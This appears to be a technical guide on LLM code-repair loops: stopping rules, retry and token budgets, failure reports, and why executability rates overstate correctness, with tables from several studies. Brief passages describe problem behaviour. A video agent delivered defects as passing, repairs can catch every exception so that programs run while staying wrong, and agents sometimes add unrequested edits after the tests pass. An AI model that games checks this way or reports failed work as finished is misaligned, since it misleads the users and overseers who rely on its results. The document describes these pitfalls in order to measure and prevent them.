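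To keep outdated traces out of repair prompts, the harness can label each trace with hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) of the program that produced it and of the test files. Before building a repair prompt, it compares these hashes with the current files and reruns the tests if they differ. It can also mark older test output in an agent's context as outdated after every edit.

### What stopping at the first pass prevents

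A loop that returns the first program to pass its tests never asks for the revision that would break it. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit by applying several stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs:

| The loop stops when | Runs that ended with an accepted program (%) | Accepted programs that were wrong (%) | Runs with an accepted, correct program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares the program finished | 99.8 | 29.5 | 70.3 |
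| The model declares it finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 |
| The model declares it finished and a further set of tests passes | 77.8 | 0.0 | 77.8 |

Adding the visible tests cut false acceptances and produced more correct results, because the loop kept revising wrong programs that the model had marked as finished. The zero in the last row comes from only 30 tasks, and Gao and colleagues calculate that it is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%.

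Stopping at the first pass keeps later repairs from breaking a correct program, but only if that program passes the tests. A correct program can fail because a test is wrong, or because a test depends on timing or a network and fails at random. Rerunning a failed test once on the same program catches many of the random failures. A program that passes only some tests isn't protected, because the loop continues. If a version passes eight of ten tests, the next repair may gain one and lose three, so the harness needs to save the better version.

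An agent may also keep editing after the tests pass, to tidy the code or add a feature nobody requested, so the harness should run the tests on the final files, whatever the agent's last test run showed.

Gao and colleagues combined three protections in one policy and compared it with an unguarded loop. The harness used an error trace only if it came from the current program. It accepted a new program only if additional tests passed, and otherwise went back to the last accepted version. Both loops used Qwen2.5 7B, had three steps, and started from the same correct and wrong programs.

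| Result | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken (of 135) | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong programs repaired (of 135) | 100 | 93 |
| Runs ending in an accepted, correct program (of 270) | 219 | 211 |

The guarded loop kept every correct program but repaired fewer wrong ones. All 13 breakages came from three tasks, so even the gain in keeping correct programs could be chance. Gao and colleagues had planned to accept the policy only if it produced fewer wrong completions and reduced correct ones by at most five points. It met neither condition, because wrong completions were too rare in both arms to compare and the loss of correct ones could have been as large as 8.5 points.

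The repairs may have been lost because a rejected program can be a useful intermediate step, with one fault fixed and another remaining, and discarding it makes the model start over. A builder can avoid this by tracking the program to return separately from the program to edit next. The loop should always return the best version so far, but the model can edit the latest one. TraceCoder takes a middle course and goes back only after a repair makes more tests fail.

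### Setting the limits

Attempts, tokens and time need separate limits, because any of them can run out first. Arimbur's token counts show why capping attempts alone doesn't limit token use. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 121,000 tokens in prompts and replies, but about 489,000 with its internal reasoning included. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 162,000 and 994,000. Before each call, the harness should also check that enough tokens remain for a whole reply.

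A retry limit has no effect if another limit always ends the run first. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues had Devstral Small 2 fix 24 real bugs in Python projects with a limit of one, three, five or eight revisions. Changing the limit made no detectable difference. Only 25 of 576 runs ended in a correct, accepted fix, and few runs used up their revisions, because each run also had limits on actions, tests, tokens and time. A builder who logs which limit ended each run can see which one to change.

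This version of the loop combines the limits with the other rules:

```
repair_within_budget(specification, tests, limits):
    best = none
    seen = empty set
    restarted = false
    prompt = specification
    while attempts, tokens and time all remain:
        program = model(prompt)
        if parsed_form(program) in seen:
            if restarted:
                return failure("repeated program", best)
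            restarted = true
            prompt = specification            # fresh program
            continue
        add parsed_form(program) to seen
        result = run_in_sandbox(program, tests)
        if every visible test passes:
            return success(program, result)
        if best is none or result passes more tests than best:
            best = (program, result)
        prompt = specification + program + result.error_trace
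    return failure("budget used up", best)
```

The harness makes one fresh start the first time a program repeats and ends the loop the second time. The fresh start needs a temperature above zero. If a program can't be parsed, the harness checks for repeats by comparing the raw text. Reruns after sandbox faults happen inside `run_in_sandbox` and don't count as attempts.

For short functions with good tests, a limit of four programs is a reasonable starting point: the first one, two repairs, and a fresh program if the repairs fail. This figure is based on separate experiments on repair rounds and fresh starts, and no study here tested the exact sequence. For builds and other tasks that reveal errors one at a time, a better rule is to continue while the loop makes progress, up to a higher limit. Progress can mean more passing tests or a build that gets further. A different error message alone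 isn't enough, since a model can keep replacing one fault with another indefinitely.

The size of the edits is another useful signal. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) studied repeated repair of security flaws. When a flaw report gave a precise location and the repair stayed local, further cycles often made progress. When the report was vague, edits spread across files, and later iterations were used to undo their side effects. If each repair touches more of the program than the last, the loop should stop or go back to the best version.

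To tune the limit, a builder can run about a hundred typical tasks with a generous budget, such as eight attempts, and record the calls and newly solved tasks in each round. Dividing the calls by the newly solved tasks gives the number of calls per additional solution in that round. The builder should score these runs on hidden tests.

### What to return when the budget ends

If the retries run out without a pass, the loop must return something that no caller can mistake for a working program. In one recorded run of *WeVisCut* (2026), an agent that edits long videos, the agent used both of its allowed repair calls without changing anything. The software then reported that "current quality is treated as passing", and the agent delivered the video with its remaining defects. In a code loop, the same rule would deliver a failed program as a finished one.

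*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system for writing agents in Scala, handles the retry limit more safely. A programmer can call the model from within an ordinary program and state the type of result it must produce. The compiler checks the model's code before it runs and returns any errors for another try. When the retries run out, the call raises an exception containing the last compiler errors. The program stops unless it catches the exception and uses a fallback. A second version of the call returns either the result or the errors as an ordinary value, so the caller can handle a failure directly.

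In *LACUNA*, the compiler rejects faulty code before any of it runs, so a rejected attempt leaves nothing to clean up. A loop that repairs runtime errors has already run its failed programs, and if those programs could write files or change a database, the harness has to restore the earlier state before it reports the failure.

For the sales function, a useful failure report might look like this:

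```
status:          failed
reason:          budget used up (4 attempts, 3,900 tokens, 41 seconds)
visible tests:   2 of 3 passed by the best program
failing test:    [None, None] should raise an error; returned 0
best program:    attempt-3/program.py (not verified)
last trace:      attempt-4/stderr.txt
```

The failure report gives the programmer the program that came closest to meeting the specification and the clause it still breaks. It should store this program outside the result field used for successful runs, so that other software doesn't mistake it for a working one. If the run stopped because the model repeated a program, the programmer could try another model or a clearer specification. A larger budget may help if the run was still making steady progress when it reached the retry limit.

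## What an executability rate measures

A loop that has worked through many tasks leaves a pile of programs and failure reports. The easiest figure to compute from them is the executability rate, the share of attempted programs that ran:

$$\text{executability rate} = \frac{\text{programs that ran}}{\text{programs attempted}}$$

Computing an executability rate doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a high rate doesn't show that the code's answers are right. The three repairs of the sales function would all score 100% on the list that caused the crash, although only one returns the right mean.

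### One name, several definitions

Papers report executability for very different kinds of program. *PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a model write programs that route driverless vehicles around a container port. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) had models turn written planning problems into Python or AMPL, a language for optimisation problems, and ran the results through a solver. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) covers generated tests for 100 Python classes. *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers generated functions that call web services, and *MARC* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that build moving 3D mechanisms such as scissor lifts.

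The table compares their definitions with that of Necula, whose Eurostat benchmark is the main example below. Mutation testing, which appears in one row, means planting small faults in the code under test and counting how many the tests catch.

| Study | A program counts as running if | Unit counted | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | it finishes without a runtime error | one of 45 test cases | 3 |
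| Ayoughi and colleagues | it compiles, runs and returns a solution | one generated program | 1, or 1 plus five repairs |
| Al-Ahmad and colleagues | the tests get through a whole round of mutation testing | one class, for each model and prompt | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | it builds a complete web request | one of 612 tasks | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues, *MARC* | the mechanism loads and has usable motion controls | one of 20 objects | a preset number of repair rounds |
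| Necula | it passes a static checker, runs, and prints valid output | one run of a task | 1 or 3 |

An executability rate can vary by a factor of about twenty depending on what counts as running. Wang and colleagues replaced Python's network libraries with fakes that recorded each request without sending it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro built a complete request in 80.6% of tasks, but the request had the right server, path and method in only 3.8%. Wang and colleagues treat the stricter figure as the real measure of executability.

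Much of that gap comes from information the prompt left out. In one task, the model had to get the current weather at a location, and it called OpenWeatherMap, a real weather service. The benchmark's reference answer used a different service, listed on the marketplace RapidAPI. When the prompt included the right service's documentation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the expected address in 76% to 82% of tasks.

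The rate also depends on whether the output must be valid. When Necula gave the model only the task, 19 of 90 programs counted as failures, and 13 of those printed something other than the single JSON object the prompt required. If all 13 finished without crashing, as seems likely, ignoring the output would raise the rate from 79% to 93%.

An executability rate can also be calculated per program or per task. Ayoughi and colleagues generated five programs for each of 60 public problems. With their best method and the two reasoning models they tested, 94.7% of the AMPL programs ran. All 60 problems had at least one program that compiled, so the share of problems with at least one program that ran would be at or near 100%. A user who generates one program per problem should expect the lower figure.

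An executability rate can include programs that ran only after retries. Hu and colleagues report 100% executability after up to three rounds. In their tests of different prompt examples, the standard set-up needed 1.73 rounds on average. Each program gets at most two extra rounds, so at least 36% of programs must have needed a repair, and fewer than 64% ran without one.

### Scores that leave out the failures

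Some papers discard programs that don't run and score only the rest, which can put an unreliable model at the top of a ranking. Al-Ahmad and colleagues calculated mutation scores this way, and reported executability beside them so that readers could see how much had been excluded.

| Author of the tests | Classes with running tests (%) | Planted faults caught, running tests only (%) | Planted faults caught if failed tests score zero (%) |
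|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 17.8 | 94.6 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 77.8 | 90.7 | about 71 |
| People | 82.0 | 88.3 | about 72 |

DeepSeek Chat had the highest average mutation score of the ten model configurations, but that average covers fewer than a fifth of the classes. The last column multiplies the other two, which reverses the order. The correction is imperfect because each configuration's tests ran on a different set of classes and some classes are harder than others, but it estimates how many faults the tests would catch on the next class, which is what a user would want to know.

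The same thing happens in *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,854 tasks in speeding up existing code. It combines running and passing into a single "correct-and-runnable rate", on which GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.9%. But Kimi K2.6 leads by 52.1% to 51.8% on the share of comparable tasks where the model matched an expert's speed. If the comparable tasks are roughly those with correct code, Kimi matched the expert on about 2% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 on about 37%.

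### The Eurostat study

Necula's 30 questions drew on seven Eurostat datasets and covered topics such as the gap between female and male unemployment and household consumption as a share of GDP. The right answers came from copies of the datasets that Necula saved on 31 August 2026, before any measured call to the model. An answer counted as correct only if it passed six checks: the program ran and printed valid output, and the answer had the right dataset, filters (such as country, year or age group), shape, values and unit.

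Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs:

- With the task only, the model got the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, and had one attempt.
- With metadata, it also got a card that listed the dataset's dimensions, codes and units, and had one attempt.
- With metadata and error feedback, it had up to three attempts and saw a cleaned-up error message after each failure.
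- With metadata and resampling, it had up to three attempts, and the harness answered each failure by resending the original request unchanged.

In both retry conditions, the harness prompted the model again only if the checker rejected the program, the program crashed, or its output was invalid. The model received no feedback on whether its answers were correct.

| Out of 90 runs | Task only | Metadata | Metadata and error feedback | Metadata and resampling |
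|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | 71 (78.9%) | 69 (76.7%) | 90 (100%) | 87 (96.7%) |
| Silent errors, as a share of those that ran | 46 (64.8%) | 23 (33.3%) | 21 (23.3%) | 18 (20.7%) |
| Correct | 25 (27.8%) | 46 (51.1%) | 69 (76.7%) | 69 (76.7%) |
| 95% interval for correct (%) | 19.6–37.8 | 40.9–61.2 | 67.0–84.2 | 67.0–84.2 |
| Average attempts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.233 | 1.189 |

The first three rows fit together exactly. Suppose that $N$ programs were attempted, $R$ of them ran, and $C$ were correct. Since a program has to run to be correct here,

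$$\frac{C}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{C}{R}$$

The silent-error rate is the share of running programs that are wrong, or $1 - C/R$. Therefore

$$\text{correctness rate} = \text{executability rate} \times (1 - \text{silent-error rate})$$

For the four conditions, using rounded figures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{task only:} \quad & 0.789 \times 0.352 \approx 0.278 \\
\text{metadata:} \quad & 0.767 \times 0.667 \approx 0.511 \\
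\text{error feedback:} \quad & 1.000 \times 0.767 = 0.767 \\
\text{resampling:} \quad & 0.967 \times 0.793 \approx 0.767
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula works only if the silent-error rate is a share of the programs that ran. If a paper divides silent errors by all attempted programs, the rate is smaller, and the reader has to subtract it from the executability rate instead of using the formula.

Adding the metadata card lowered executability from 78.9% to 76.7% and nearly doubled correctness, from 27.8% to 51.1%. A builder who watched only the executability rate would have removed the card. The drop amounts to two programs out of 90, and the 95% intervals, roughly 69% to 86% and 67% to 84%, overlap almost entirely. A full breakdown shows that the failures behind the two similar rates had little in common:

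| Condition | Correct | Wrong filters | Wrong shape | Wrong unit | Wrong values | Rejected by the static checker | Crash or invalid output | Provider error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 25 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Metadata | 46 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Metadata and error feedback | 69 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metadata and resampling | 69 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

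Without the card, the model often guessed the codes that select a population or an indicator, and 39 programs ran without error on the wrong slice of data. With the card, only four did. Wrong shapes and units became more common, probably because Necula recorded only the first check that an answer failed, and more answers now passed the filter check. Most failures to run were caused by badly formatted output without the card, and by the checker's ban on importing `sys` with it.

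### What the retries added

Error feedback brought executability to 100%, but 23.3% of the answers were still silently wrong. Resampling also produced 69 correct answers, with slightly fewer attempts. Twelve runs were correct only with feedback and 12 only with resampling. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −12.2 to 13.3 points, so either method could be moderately better. The feedback covered only crashes, banned imports and output format, not the statistics, so the tie doesn't rule out a benefit from richer feedback.

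With error feedback, 20 runs needed a retry. All 20 ended with a program that ran, and 14 of those programs were correct. With resampling, 15 runs needed a retry. Thirteen ended with a program that ran, and 10 of those programs were correct.

The retries added less than the final totals suggest. Subtracting the retried runs leaves 55 correct first programs under error feedback and 59 under resampling, compared with 46 when the model had only one attempt. The conditions with metadata all began with the same prompt, so these differences are probably due to chance. Of the 23 extra correct answers in each retry condition, retries supplied 14 with feedback and 10 with resampling. Necula compares only the final totals, which puts the gain over a single attempt at 25.6 points for both conditions, but retries account for about 16 of those points with feedback and 11 with resampling.

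The silent-error rate also has a weakness, because it depends on the scorer. When the prompt left out the two output rules described earlier, the loop with error feedback scored 23.4 points lower, while the two single-attempt conditions scored 2.2 and 6.7 points lower. Most of the loop's loss came from the seven ranking questions, where the programs had computed the right figures but the scorer counted them as silent errors.

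### Why repair weakens the rate as evidence

The executability rate before any repair gives some information about the model. A program that calls a nonexistent function or reads a column missing from the data shows that the model made a false assumption, and it may have made others. Repairing the program until it runs removes this evidence but doesn't necessarily correct the false assumptions.

A simple model shows the effect. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt runs and $c$ the chance that a running program is correct, and suppose that the loop stops at the first program that runs. If attempts are independent, then after $k$ attempts

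$$\text{executability} = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{correctness} = c\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]$$

With $p = 0.78$ and $c = 0.77$, values close to those of the Eurostat loop, the two rates develop like this:

| Attempts allowed | Executability (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 76.2 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 77.0 |

As retries increase, executability approaches 100% for any value of $p$ above zero, while correctness levels off at $c$. After a few retries, the executability rate mostly measures the retry budget. The model favors repair because it assumes that $c$ stays the same, but a repair that hides the error, for instance by catching every exception, raises the executability rate and lowers $c$.

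Ayoughi and colleagues ran each of their methods with and without repair. The table shows the results for AMPL programs generated directly from the problem description. Each figure is out of 300 programs, and "exact" means that the solution matched the known answer with no error.

| Model | Ran, no repair | Ran, up to five repairs | Exact, no repair | Exact, up to five repairs | Exact share of running programs |
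|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 121 | 251 | 84 | 106 | 69% → 42% |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 210 | 82 | 134 | 67% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 236 | 280 | 176 | 165 | 75% → 59% |
| o4-mini | 225 | 280 | 161 | 197 | 72% → 70% |

Repair more than doubled the number of Gemini 1.5 Flash programs that ran, from 121 to 251, but added only 22 exact solutions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 more programs ran with repair, but 11 fewer were exact. Repair can't have caused that loss directly, because the loop stops changing a program once it runs. The two conditions must have started from separately generated programs, and the batch without repair happened to contain more exact solutions.

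The exact share doesn't always fall with repair. Ayoughi and colleagues also tested Python, and they tested both languages with an added step in which the model first sorted the problem description into objectives, parameters, variables and constraints. Across the four models, executability rose with repair in 15 of 16 comparisons, while the exact share of running programs fell in nine and rose in seven. A gain in executability was therefore a poor guide to changes in the quality of the programs that ran.

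An executability rate can't distinguish between systems that all reach 100%. In *MARC*, Yang, Hao and colleagues compared their system with Articraft, an earlier agent that also writes programs for 3D mechanisms, using the same model for both. Every output of both systems loaded and had working controls. Their system met all the structural and motion requirements for 60% of the objects, while Articraft met them all for none. In one of Articraft's lamps, the two heads moved when driven, but their crossing pivots separated.

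Hu and colleagues' port study shows the same limit. All 45 programs ran, but only 42 were correct, and the other three were based on misread requirements. In one, a vehicle carrying dangerous goods had to follow a designated safe stretch of road during its trip, but the program confined the whole trip to that stretch. Because the program ran, there was no error message to expose the mistake.

### Where the rate is useful

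A program that can't run can't give the right answer, except where the specification asks for an error. The executability rate is therefore an upper limit on correctness. It takes little effort to measure, and a builder can compute it on a thousand real user requests without tests or known answers. If only 60% of the programs run, at least 40% of the requests failed.

Before repair, the executability rate is also a fair guide to which model is better. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 synthetic datasets and asked for programs that estimate a causal effect, such as the effect of a policy. Each model had one attempt per dataset. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran, and 66 of those (15.5%) gave an estimate far from the reference or no usable estimate.

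Zhang and colleagues then ranked the models by executability and by correctness. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.81, which is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seven models form 21 pairs, so 0.81 corresponds to 19 pairs in the same order and two reversed. The executability ranking would have identified the strong models without any reference answers.

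That agreement held at the level of models, and it doesn't justify trusting an individual program because it runs. Of the programs that ran, 98% of Claude Sonnet's were correct, but 35 of Kimi's 45 were wrong. The silent-error rate, the share of running programs counted as wrong, also depended on how it was scored. Zhang and colleagues changed their scorer three times after collecting most of the outputs, and the rate fell from 56.1% to 33.1% to 15.5% at the stages they report. Executability needs no reference estimate, so most of these changes didn't affect it. Its own flaw was that truncated programs counted against the model, and Gemini hit the output length limit in 55 of its 100 responses.

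The rate is perhaps most useful for finding problems in the set-up, such as truncation. A sudden fall in executability, or one that affects many tasks in the same way, usually has a single cause. In Al-Ahmad and colleagues' study, Claude models produced running tests for only 46% to 69% of the classes. Most of the failures occurred because the prompt's import line had the wrong capitalization in the class name. The models copied the line, and Python couldn't find the class. Necula's 15 rejected imports of `sys` are a fault of the same type.

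A reference program helps distinguish set-up failures from model failures. In Al-Ahmad and colleagues' benchmark, the human-written tests ran for only 82 of the 100 classes. Since people wrote those tests for these classes, the other 18 failures probably come from the tools, the time limit or the benchmark itself. A model that reaches 78% is therefore only about four percentage points below the practical ceiling.

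### Judging code without running it

Wang and colleagues found that judging a program by its appearance, without running it in a sandbox, can mislead. They compared each generated program with a developer's code for the same task using CodeBLEU, which scores similarity in wording and structure. A simple baseline that copied real code from the most similar task in the training data scored highest, but none of its 612 programs made a request with the right server, path and method. In another case, the task mentioned Google trends and RapidAPI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the service `realtime-google-trends` instead of `google-realtime-trends-data-api`.

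The text around a program is not much better as a guide to its correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that responses named the true direction of the effect for 67.8% of the correct programs and 60.0% of the incorrect ones.

A builder who still wants people to screen programs can first compare their verdicts with the sandbox's results. Raw agreement flatters the reviewers, because a guess is often right by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

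$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The readers agreed on 55 of the 100 programs ($p_o = 0.55$), and kappa was 0.05, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 53.

Web-service code is probably hard to judge by eye. A reader can see that a request is well formed but not whether the server's address is right, and a wrong address was the models' most common mistake. People would probably do better on the sales function, where the missing entry is easy to see. But generated code tends to look tidy whether or not it works, and running it in a sandbox shows within seconds whether it does.

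### What to report

An executability rate is informative only next to the figures that show how the loop arrived at it. For a repair loop, the report should contain:

- the definition of running, including whether the output had to be valid and whether rejected or truncated programs count as attempts;
- the number of tasks, and the number of runs per task;
- the executability rate before any repair and again after each retry;
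- the correctness rate over all attempted tasks, with failures to run counted as wrong;
- the silent-error rate, as a share of the programs that ran;
- the average number of attempts, and the result of resampling with the same budget;
- a confidence interval for each rate;
- the environment: the model and date, the time and memory limits, network access, package versions, and the output rules in the prompt.

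In Necula's loop with error feedback, the number of runs that finished on each attempt follows from the average of 1.233 attempts.

```
tasks:                  30, three runs each (90 runs)
running means:          passed the checker, no crash, valid JSON output
ran after attempt 1:    70 of 90   78%   (95% interval 68 to 85)
ran after attempt 2:    89 of 90   99%   (94 to 100)
ran after attempt 3:    90 of 90  100%   (96 to 100)
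correct, attempt 1:     55 of 90   61%   (51 to 71)
correct, final:         69 of 90   77%   (67 to 84)
silent errors, final:   21 of 90   23%   (16 to 33)
attempts per run:       1.23
resampling, same limit: 69 of 90 correct
environment:            Claude Sonnet 5, 2 September 2026; 45-second limit;
                        network access to Eurostat only
```

The interval for a perfect score starts at 96% because a loop that fails one time in fifty could easily succeed 90 times in a row. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the 90 runs as independent, while three runs of one question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the study would have only 30 independent results, and the interval for 77% correct would widen to roughly 59% to 88%.

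When comparing conditions, Necula allowed for this by drawing whole tasks at random, each with all three of its runs, and recomputing the difference 50,000 times. A builder can do the same with a few lines of code. The model calls for all 360 runs cost about $6.48.
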